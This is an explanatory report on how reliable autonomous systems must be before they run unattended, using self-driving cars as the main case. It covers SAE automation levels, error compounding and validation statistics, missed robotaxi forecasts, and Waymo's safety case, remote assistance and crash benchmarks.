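# When Autonomy Is Dependable Enough to Deploy: Evidence from Self-Driving Cars and Automated Professional Services

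## What separates a demonstration from dependable service

Self-driving cars and the AI systems that now read medical scans, draft legal papers, answer customers and write software could all do impressive work some time before anyone could leave them to do it alone. A video of a completed drive shows that a car's software can handle that route on that day, but a car sent out empty every morning has to handle whatever happens on the road with nobody in the seat to correct it. Getting from the first to the second can take years. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo. He thought at the time that the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

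A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, usually on occasions its makers chose and without a count of how often it fails. A dependable system fails rarely enough, mildly enough and predictably enough for the use in question, so the same system may be dependable for one use and unfit for another. In assisted operation, a person supervises the system or approves its output before it takes effect, as when a lawyer reads and signs letters drafted by a program. In unattended operation, the output or action takes effect without a person checking it first, as when a chatbot grants a customer a refund.

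### Who drives, and where

Car engineers have the most developed vocabulary for this difference. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an international association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 2 and 4 matter most for deployment. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises it and watches the road. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a consumer chart from the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

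Levels 2 and 4 differ most when something breaks. The driver deals with the fault at Level 2, while a Level 4 system must itself reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in the edition SAE issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, gives the example of a car in a mapped city centre that suffers a serious fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A system that can do this in only some of the situations that require it does not count as Level 4. The same text defines operation as driverless when the car is empty or when nobody aboard is driving or standing by to take over.

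An SAE level describes the roles that designers gave to the human and the machine, not how well either performs them. In SAE's own example, a driver who neglects to watch the road while using cruise control is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a system designed for Level 4 would still be Level 4 if it crashed every week. Driverless operation can also involve people. Fleet operators may provide remote assistance, in which people elsewhere respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance without driving it continuously. Karpathy suspects that this hides a good deal of human work, although he told Patel that he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's arrangements.

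The definition of Level 4 depends heavily on the phrase "within set conditions". Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes this as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function, such as in freeway traffic jams or in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Work outside the car also has an operating domain. An agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools) might handle invoices in English, from known suppliers, below a certain sum. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest way to make a system more reliable, and a failure rate means very little without a stated domain. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence;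 without all three, nobody can check the claim.

### How errors add up over many steps

A small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure over a long task. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software agents, gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting twenty steps right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

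| Success at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent needs to succeed at about 99.7% of its steps to complete 95% of its twenty-step tasks. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer, writes in a guest article for VentureBeat that a firm running a ten-step workflow ten times a day, with a 99% success rate at each step, can expect roughly one interruption a day.

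Real steps are seldom independent, and the dependence between them can greatly raise or lower the success rate of the whole task. Alenezi calls p^n an upper bound in practice because errors correlate and cascade, which is too strong. If each of twenty steps succeeds in 95% of runs and the steps are independent, the task succeeds 36% of the time. If the failures all fall in the same runs, for example because the agent misread the request, the task succeeds 95% of the time. If no two failures fall in the same run, each step spoils a different 5% of runs and the task never succeeds. The exact success rate is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. An early error that ruins later steps makes the run worse but doesn't lower this rate, because the run had already failed.

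Back-ups add less protection when they tend to fail together. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent. If both are copies of one model, they may miss the same errors, and the second then adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong combined figure.

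Error recovery raises an agent's success rate. Suppose that the twenty-step agent notices four in five of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success. Success per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and success over the whole task from 36% to about 79%. If the agent noticed every failure, success over the whole task would reach 95%. The gain depends on detecting errors, and a wrong figure that looks right will go unnoticed. A person can check for errors at chosen points, but the operation is then assisted at those points.

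The agent can also escalate a case, or hand it to a person. Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and escalates instead of inventing a conclusion. That seems right for safety, but a system can avoid nearly all errors by escalating nearly all its work, so a success rate should be reported with an escalation rate.

### What a clean record proves

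All of this assumes the failure rate is known. Estimating it is harder, because even a moderately unreliable system can run for a while without failing.

Call the true failure rate f. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a run, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

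An office that wants to claim with 95% confidence that its invoice agent fails less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 clean runs. An agent that really failed on 1% of invoices would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in twenty, which is the remaining 5% risk of error. A single failure raises the requirement to about 475 runs. Even a demonstration of 20 clean runs leaves room for a failure rate of 14%. One clean run, such as the drive on video, excludes only failure rates above 95%, and it can't exclude even those if somebody picked the best of several attempts.

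The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the work to come and the system stays the same, and both conditions are easy to break. Success on 300 tidy invoices from one supplier is weak evidence of how the system will handle other invoices, and repeating one request 300 times tests only that request. Pan and colleagues want any affected part retested whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, since evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. This rule is demanding for products whose makers update them every few weeks.

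*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to cars. It uses the formula C = 1 − R^n, where R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, n is the number of miles and C is the confidence. The human benchmark, the failure rate of people doing comparable work, was the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than 0.5% of that distance.

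Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would on average be involved in three deaths over that distance, and would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for fleets that do have crashes. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. The table gives their results for three kinds of harm.

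| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

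Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If the cars cut deaths by 5% instead of 20%, the distance required in the last calculation rises to 215 billion miles. Crashes and injuries are common enough for a fleet to gather useful evidence about them much sooner, but a good record on minor crashes does not show that the cars reduce deaths.

The time needed to drive the statistically required mileage depends on the size of the fleet. In a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed only a hundred cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars on public roads already amount to a deployment, so the proof would come after the decision it was supposed to inform. Using safety drivers creates another difficulty, because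 when they take over in time they prevent some of the failures that the test needs to count. Engineers then have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention.

The safety record that driverless cars must match also improves over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because manufacturers improved their vehicles, so a driverless car that matches last decade's drivers may be less safe than this decade's. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving alone. They recommend adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes, under regulations that change as evidence comes in. They expect some uncertainty to remain even with these measures.

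### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Karpathy described his Tesla years to Patel as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In about five years, he said, the team went through perhaps two or three nines, with more still to go.

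If he is right, onlookers will tend to underestimate the work that remains. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% removes nine failures from every hundred runs, a change anyone watching can see. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes the same labour but removes only nine failures from every ten thousand runs, which would hardly show in a demonstration.

This is one engineer's observation from one project, not a law. Karpathy gave no failure counts, was unsure whether the number of nines was two or three, and did not say whether he meant nines per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. Later nines might take more work because engineers need roughly 10,000 trips to see a fault that occurs once in 10,000. They might also take less, since a bigger fleet encounters rare faults sooner and a better underlying model may remove many kinds of fault at once. Patel put a version of this second argument to Karpathy,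 suggesting that automating a new kind of work might be more like moving a finished self-driving car to another city, because current AI models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building. Karpathy doubted that the models already provide so much, though he granted that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

He also limits the claim to work where failure has serious consequences. Driving is his main case, and he adds production software, where a mistake can expose the personal records of millions of people. He exempts much casual programming, where a broken result does little harm.

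Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials to prove. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure to claim 99% reliability, 3,000 to claim 99.9% and 30,000 to claim 99.99%. Office agents can run thousands of short tasks in a day, but a wrong entry in a ledger can go unnoticed in a way that a serious car crash cannot, so somebody has to check the thousands of results before they count as successes.

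### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate counts all failures equally, regardless of severity. Alenezi observes that a 94% success rate may be entirely acceptable in one setting and unusable in another. The difference usually depends on what happens in the other 6% of cases. A firm might tolerate an agent that misfiles 6% of letters, but not one that sends 6% of payments to the wrong account. Similarly, a developer can reduce total crashes while rare, severe crashes become more frequent, so failures should also be counted by severity.

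It also matters whether an operator can predict which cases will fail. Suppose an invoice agent makes nearly all its errors on handwritten invoices. Its operator can send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest unattended. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all invoices, a person would have to check every one, and the agent would save much less work. Pan and colleagues list predictability, consistency, and recoverability among the things that average accuracy does not measure.

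How much autonomy a given failure rate can support often depends on whether the errors can be undone. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, and an office can correct a draft before sending it, but nobody can recall leaked personal data or undo a collision. Someone still has to find a reversible error before the harm spreads, so how quickly errors are detected matters as much as whether they can be reversed.

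People also make mistakes in the same work. On Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers avoid deaths with almost eight nines of reliability per mile and reported crashes with between five and six, a far higher standard than the phrase "human error" might suggest. The overall death rate includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile as the average, so leaving them out would set a stricter test for driverless cars. Whether a machine should have to match people or clearly beat them is disputed, but either test requires a human error rate. National statistics record road deaths, but the errors of an invoice clerk or a contract reviewer generally have to be measured first, by giving people the same cases as the machine. An agent that gets 3% of invoices wrong would be a poor replacement for a clerk who gets 1% wrong, but a good one for a clerk who gets 5% wrong, provided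 that its errors are no worse and no harder to correct.

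## Driverless-car forecasts from 2004 to 2020 and what came of them

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. The vehicles improved so quickly between races that widespread use began to seem only a few years away.

On 13 March 2004, 15 finalists set out across the Mojave Desert from Barstow, California, towards Primm, Nevada, for a $1 million prize from DARPA. Nobody finished, and the prize was not awarded. The best vehicle covered about seven of the course's 150 miles, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007). On 8 October 2005, five vehicles finished DARPA's second desert course, which was 132 miles long. Stanford University's vehicle won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles per hour. All but one of the 23 finalists beat the best distance of 2004. The qualifying rounds had led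 DARPA's director, Tony Tether, to expect the improvement. In R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*, he recalled that seven and a half miles had seemed "quite an achievement" the year before.

DARPA moved its third race to a former air base at Victorville, California, on 3 November 2007 because the desert had no traffic. The vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions among other robots and cars with human drivers, which DARPA described as a first in an urban setting. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished the course of roughly 55 miles. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, came first in just over four hours. DARPA presented the result as proof that autonomous urban driving was possible.

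The 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge showed that driverless cars could complete an urban course, but not that they could do so dependably. Five of the eleven finalists did not finish. The six that did drove about 330 miles between them, far too few to compare their safety with that of American drivers, who have a reported crash about once in 530,000 miles on Kalra and Paddock's figures.

Google hired from the leading teams when it began its road programme in 2009. Sebastian Thrun had led Stanford's team, and Chris Urmson had been technical director of Carnegie Mellon's. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, chose ten 100-mile routes in California for a car to complete without help from the person at the wheel. The team had completed all ten by the end of 2010, which showed that the cars could drive on real streets and not only on a closed air base. But the engineers knew the routes in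 advance and could repeat each one until the car got through it, so the results did not show how often the car would fail. In six years, self-driving cars had gone from covering seven miles of desert to a thousand miles of public road, and a taxi service looked like the natural next step.

### What the companies forecast

Brin gave his forecast in September 2012, when California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on driverless cars. Nissan announced its target in August 2013. Urmson gave his forecast in a TED talk in March 2015 and related it to his own family. Ford and the ride-hailing company Lyft followed about a month apart in 2016, Lyft through an essay by its co-founder John Zimmer, *The Third Transportation Revolution*. In November 2017, General Motors gave investors a date.

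Whether the forecasts were right depends on what counts as the arrival of driverless cars. A member of the public had taken a driverless ride by 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car. Paid driverless service open to anyone in one area began in October 2020, when Waymo, the successor to Google's car project, opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. By late 2026, no country had reached general availability, where people in most cities can summon or buy a driverless car. The table scores each forecast by whether any company had reached the predicted milestone by the predicted date.

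| Forecast | Due | A driverless ride | Paid service in one area | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: "ordinary people" will experience it within a number of years one can count on one hand | 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| Nissan, 2013: "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Yes | Yes, by under three months | No |
| Urmson, 2015: his son, 11, could get a licence in four and a half years, and his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | 2019 | Yes | No | No |
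| Ford, 2016: a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" in a commercial ride service | 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zimmer, 2016: autonomous fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| General Motors, 2017: a large-scale commercial launch in dense cities | 2019 | Yes | No | No |

All the forecasts pass the single-ride test and fail the general-availability test. Half pass the paid-service test, but that split doesn't reflect how good the forecasts were. Brin's forecast required fairly little of the technology and fails because he made it so early. Zimmer's passes, although he predicted that a majority of his company's rides would be driverless and missed that by an enormous margin. Urmson's promise was the most demanding if taken literally, because a teenager can do without a licence only if driverless cars go everywhere he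 needs to go.

The scoring also favors the carmakers because it counts Waymo's launch toward their forecasts. Those forecasts were about the carmakers' own vehicles, and all three missed. In 2020, Nissan's cars still needed a driver to supervise them. Ford's partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 without opening a driverless service to the public. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise first carried the public without a driver in February 2022, just over two years late.

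Brooks (2026) gives a much harsher count in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, keeps a chart of twenty forecasts by major executives, as they stood in 2017. Eighteen fell due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none has yet come true. He also complains that the goal moved, because people once understood a self-driving car as a family car that needed no driver and now understand it as a taxi service.

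Companies and reporters at the time also failed to distinguish clearly between stages of progress. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks recalls a news story that driverless cars had arrived in Tokyo, but the service it described was one taxi making four round trips a day on a single route, with a person in the driver's seat.

### What Brooks predicted instead

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a "no earlier than" date, and many readers thought them very pessimistic.

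| Brooks's prediction for driverless taxis in the US | No earlier than | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, but Brooks does not count services that rely on remote staff |
| Ten major cities, with extended areas | 2025 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
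| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Brooks has already marked this as correct |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point within a limited area of one major city | 2032 | Brooks concedes that Waymo in San Francisco "looks and feels like this" |
| All streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

Brooks's record on the spread of the technology is very good. His 50-city prediction would fail only if Waymo doubled its number of cities in 2026 and then multiplied it by five in 2027, which nobody expects. But San Francisco residents can already summon an empty car to most addresses in the city, which is close to what he said would take until 2032, and it arrived about eight years early. He avoids scoring this as a miss by pointing to the people who help the cars remotely, and he has added a scoring category for such cases, "hemming and hawing."

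This is partly right. Brooks notes that Cruise admitted that humans intervened a few percent of the time, and that the business case for removing the driver is weaker if staff elsewhere do some of the driver's work. But he also says that Level 4 means driving without such help, even though SAE's own definition allows it.

Brooks also applies this rule inconsistently. In his mid-year scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxes it for the 50-city prediction and counts Waymo-style services. This doesn't change the result, because 50 cities remain out of reach either way. Relaxing the rule for the 2032 prediction would make it a clear miss, but he leaves that prediction open.

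Brooks's format also makes his forecasts somewhat harder to get wrong. A "no earlier than" date fails only if the event comes early, and it stays correct if the event never comes. The executives had mostly named a date by which something would happen, which is easier to get wrong when progress is slow. Still, Brooks published his dates when early ones were fashionable, and his would have been a much better guide for anyone planning a business around 50 cities.

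### Why service came late

The best-supported explanation for the missed forecasts is edge cases, or rare situations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of machine learning, said in a 2016 interview that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with situations they had not met before. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, which he wrote in August 2023, reprints the interview and gives the example of Google's engineers, whose big achievement in late 2015 was getting the system to recognize leaves. Days before he wrote it, California had allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week of that decision, one driverless car had got stuck in wet concrete, and about ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre.

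Brooks reports that in November 2025 a delivery truck was stopped outside his house on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo came downhill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he walked towards it until it stopped. A human driver would have seen that the truck was not going to move and turned round. The Waymo eventually turned round too, and Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it where to go.

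Marcus went further and called expanding without a solution to edge cases "insane". Events since 2023 count at least partly against that, because driverless services have grown many times over without anyone producing a general solution. Operators restricted where their cars drove and hired people to respond when the cars got stuck. This was slower and more expensive than the forecasters had imagined, but it did not require the software to understand everything. The optimists were partly right about this. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an early essay by Brooks, argued that edge cases put fully driverless cars much further off than many executives thought, though he never doubted that the cars would come. Another of his essays covered the difficulty of interacting with pedestrians, and *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* replied that cars lack body language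 and eye contact but that good effort should overcome this.

The difficulty of validation explains less about when the first robotaxi services opened than one might expect. The Chinese internet company Baidu (2026) reported that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had driven over 240 million kilometres (about 149 million miles) with nobody at the wheel by August 2026. That is little more than half of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock gave as a minimum. Yet according to Baidu and Uber, Apollo Go was already giving more than 250,000 rides a week in the autumn of 2025, when its driverless total was about 87 million miles. The lack of statistical proof on deaths did not stop the service from opening, because companies and regulators went ahead on weaker evidence. Validation may well have slowed the more careful operators, but there is no sign that it set the date of the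 first services.

The need for local preparation is clearest in how services expanded once the cars worked. Waymo went from three US cities to five during 2025. The Chinese operator WeRide made passengers choose from a fixed list of hundreds of stops until it began piloting a way around this in Guangzhou and Beijing, as it announced in *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025). Apollo Go had run driverless services for years when it started on London's roads in July 2026, but it still began with safety operators aboard and planned to admit the public only in 2027, as Baidu announced. Each city also needs depots, cleaners and people to recover stranded cars. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Detailed maps are also part of this preparation, but the pace of these roll-outs doesn't show how much mapping slowed them compared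 with permits, testing and staffing.

Patel asked Karpathy whether automating further work resembles moving a finished car to another city. Moving driverless cars to a new city has become faster, but it still takes months or longer. Dubai gave Apollo Go a permit to test without a safety driver in January 2026, and paid driverless rides began there in March. In London, the process is expected to take a year or more.

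A shortage of money cannot explain the early delay, since Marcus put total funding at over $100 billion by 2023. Money did determine which companies stayed in the business, and Brooks points out that all three companies to run uncrewed taxi services in the US had General Motors, Google or Amazon behind them. A lack of money may now limit growth. *Pony AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. WeRide had an operating loss of 431 million yuan on revenue of 114 million in the first quarter.

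Forecasters' incentives could explain why the predicted dates were so early, though not why the engineering took so long. A company that names a near date finds it easier to raise money and hire, and Brooks notes that the prospect of robotaxi income persuaded many Tesla buyers to pay in advance for software. The errors in his chart are all dates that were too early, which fits this explanation. People in the industry may also have been more cautious among themselves. Robohub's *The Two Cultures of Robocars* contrasts carmakers, which expected to climb the SAE levels one at a time, with Google, which was going straight to Level 4. It also mentions a feeling at industry sessions that only a modest fraction of cars would drive themselves in the early 2020s.

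None of this shows that the executives knew their forecasts were too optimistic. Honest people who had watched the DARPA vehicles improve might have made the same mistake, and Brooks's chart collects prominent forecasts, which leaves out most cautious ones. Brooks himself offers a more charitable explanation than dishonesty. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* argues that people confuse the pace of research with the very different pace of deployment, and so take a good demonstration as a sign that a launch is near. Brooks has interests of his own, as the founder of a robotics company whose machines he contrasts favourably with Waymo's because they need no remote staff.

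Rare situations therefore seem to explain most of the wait before the first services, and local preparation seems to explain much of their slow spread since. Incentives probably made the forecasts worse, though the evidence for that is circumstantial.

### Driverless service in late 2026

Autonomous vehicles first completed the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, in October 2005. Fifteen years later, in October 2020, Waymo opened the first driverless service to the public. By late 2026 there were several other such services, most of them Chinese.

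Driverless freight came later than driverless taxis. Urmson left Google in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, which began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put a human observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although it maintained that the system did not need one. In China, Pony.ai's truck business brought in $18.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its robotaxis did.

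Amazon's Zoox builds a pod with no steering wheel or pedals. By July 2026 it had carried more than 500,000 riders, according to company figures in Qazinform's *Amazon's Zoox wins approval to launch paid robotaxi service in U.S.* (2026). All of them rode free, because the pod did not meet federal vehicle standards and Zoox could not charge. On 30 July NHTSA exempted the pod from several of those standards. The exemption lasts two years, covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and requires extra reporting of crashes and other incidents. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) gave 10 August as the earliest date for fares in Las Vegas. California still required its own permits, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

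Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. It sold driverless rides in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and its service area in Guangzhou had grown to more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). In Zagreb it had so far run only driverless test rides with invited passengers. WeRide had about 1,300 robotaxis in April, up from nearly 750 the previous October, and in China each was taking more than 17 orders a day, the company reported in *WRD 3.0 Becomes China's First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026). It had run fully driverless commercial services in parts of Guangzhou and Beijing since at least 2025 and had a permit to run them in Abu Dhabi.

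Apollo Go is the largest of these by published distance. Baidu told investors that by the end of October 2026 Apollo Go's cars had covered more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, 34 million of them in the third quarter, and that its service covered 30 cities. But the list of cities appears to include places where Apollo Go is still testing, and nearly a third of the 350 million kilometres it had reported in August were driven with a person at the wheel. Its 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026 are a better measure of unattended service. They average about 246,000 a week, more than double the figure a year earlier but no higher than the weekly figure it had announced for the previous autumn.

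Baidu reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres up to the end of June, which implies about sixteen deployments in all. That is enough to reveal a large difference from human drivers, but Baidu did not publish a human rate for the same roads. In November its chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers (Gasgoo, *Robin Li states at APEC*, 2026). Without the human rate, nobody outside the company can check his claim.

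## Waymo: removing the driver and measuring the crashes

Waymo publishes its driverless miles city by city and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar streets, a comparison that Baidu's safety claim lacks. Outsiders can therefore check much of Waymo's result. But Waymo has to decide that its cars are ready before any such figures exist.

### Deciding to remove the driver

The company makes this decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says its staff break down the possible hazards and set acceptance criteria for them. They then test each candidate version of the software and hardware against the criteria, covering the vehicle's design, its driving and the operation that supports it. A version that drives well could still fail if, for instance, the car could not stop safely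 after losing its main brakes. The safety case also includes a separate review of whether the process is sound.

In simulation, engineers compare the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model human driver who is sober and watching the danger develop. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The perfect score is weaker evidence of skill, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with any program that keeps to the speed limit would prevent many crashes. To avoid the 82%, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

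On the road, Waymo's cars first drive with a trained specialist supervising at the wheel. Waymo then removes the specialist and carries only its own employees, and it admits the public later, usually in a limited area. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists the driverless miles for each year to 2024, and the first-year mileage was small in every city. The last column gives Waymo's own totals.

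| Driverless miles (millions) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.33 | 0.45 | 6.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco | – | 0.07 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | – | – | 0.14 | 5.0 | 67.1 |
| Austin | – | – | – | 0.56 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | – | – | – | – | 8.6 |

A slow start limits the damage an undiscovered fault can do, but it also yields little evidence about safety. Human drivers would have averaged less than one injury crash over the 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, so a clean record there proved almost nothing. Waymo had to rely on simulation, supervised driving and its experience in Phoenix.

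The main weakness of the process is that Waymo writes the acceptance criteria and decides when a release has met them. Crash data provide a later check, although Waymo says that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make the cars safe enough. A fault in the newest version could also take months to show up in Waymo's overall crash record, even though about four-fifths of its driverless miles date from after 2024.

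### What the remote staff do

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car that meets something unusual sends a question to a remote agent, who replies with information or a suggestion, and the software decides whether to use it. The agents do not watch cars continuously, and they do not steer or brake. The exception, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), is the US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped car.

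In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The overseas agents need a local driving licence but not an American one.

It is harder to establish how often the cars need this help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026) counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026 (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That is about four per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The number of requests may be higher,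 since a car could request help without stopping.

Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February, which at the California rate would mean nearly 20,000 stops. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, so by this rough estimate each would handle a stop about every 36 minutes. An agent responding that rarely could not be driving 43 cars. The agents do influence the cars, however. In one case described by Markey's office, a car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information, although Waymo says that its software can reject bad advice.

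At four stops per 100 rides, Waymo's cars still escalate too often for the company to do without the staff.

### Building a human benchmark

A raw count of Waymo's crashes would make it look far worse than human drivers. From 2021 until a change in June 2025, NHTSA required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage. For human drivers, NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police.

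Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sets of records are more likely to capture: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. If police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag deployment rate because no good estimate of underreporting exists, or the serious injury rate because police miss fewer of those crashes.

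The unit of measurement can also distort the comparison. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human rate must count vehicles too. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's record with the first rate would make the fleet look about 75% worse than human drivers even if it were equally safe.

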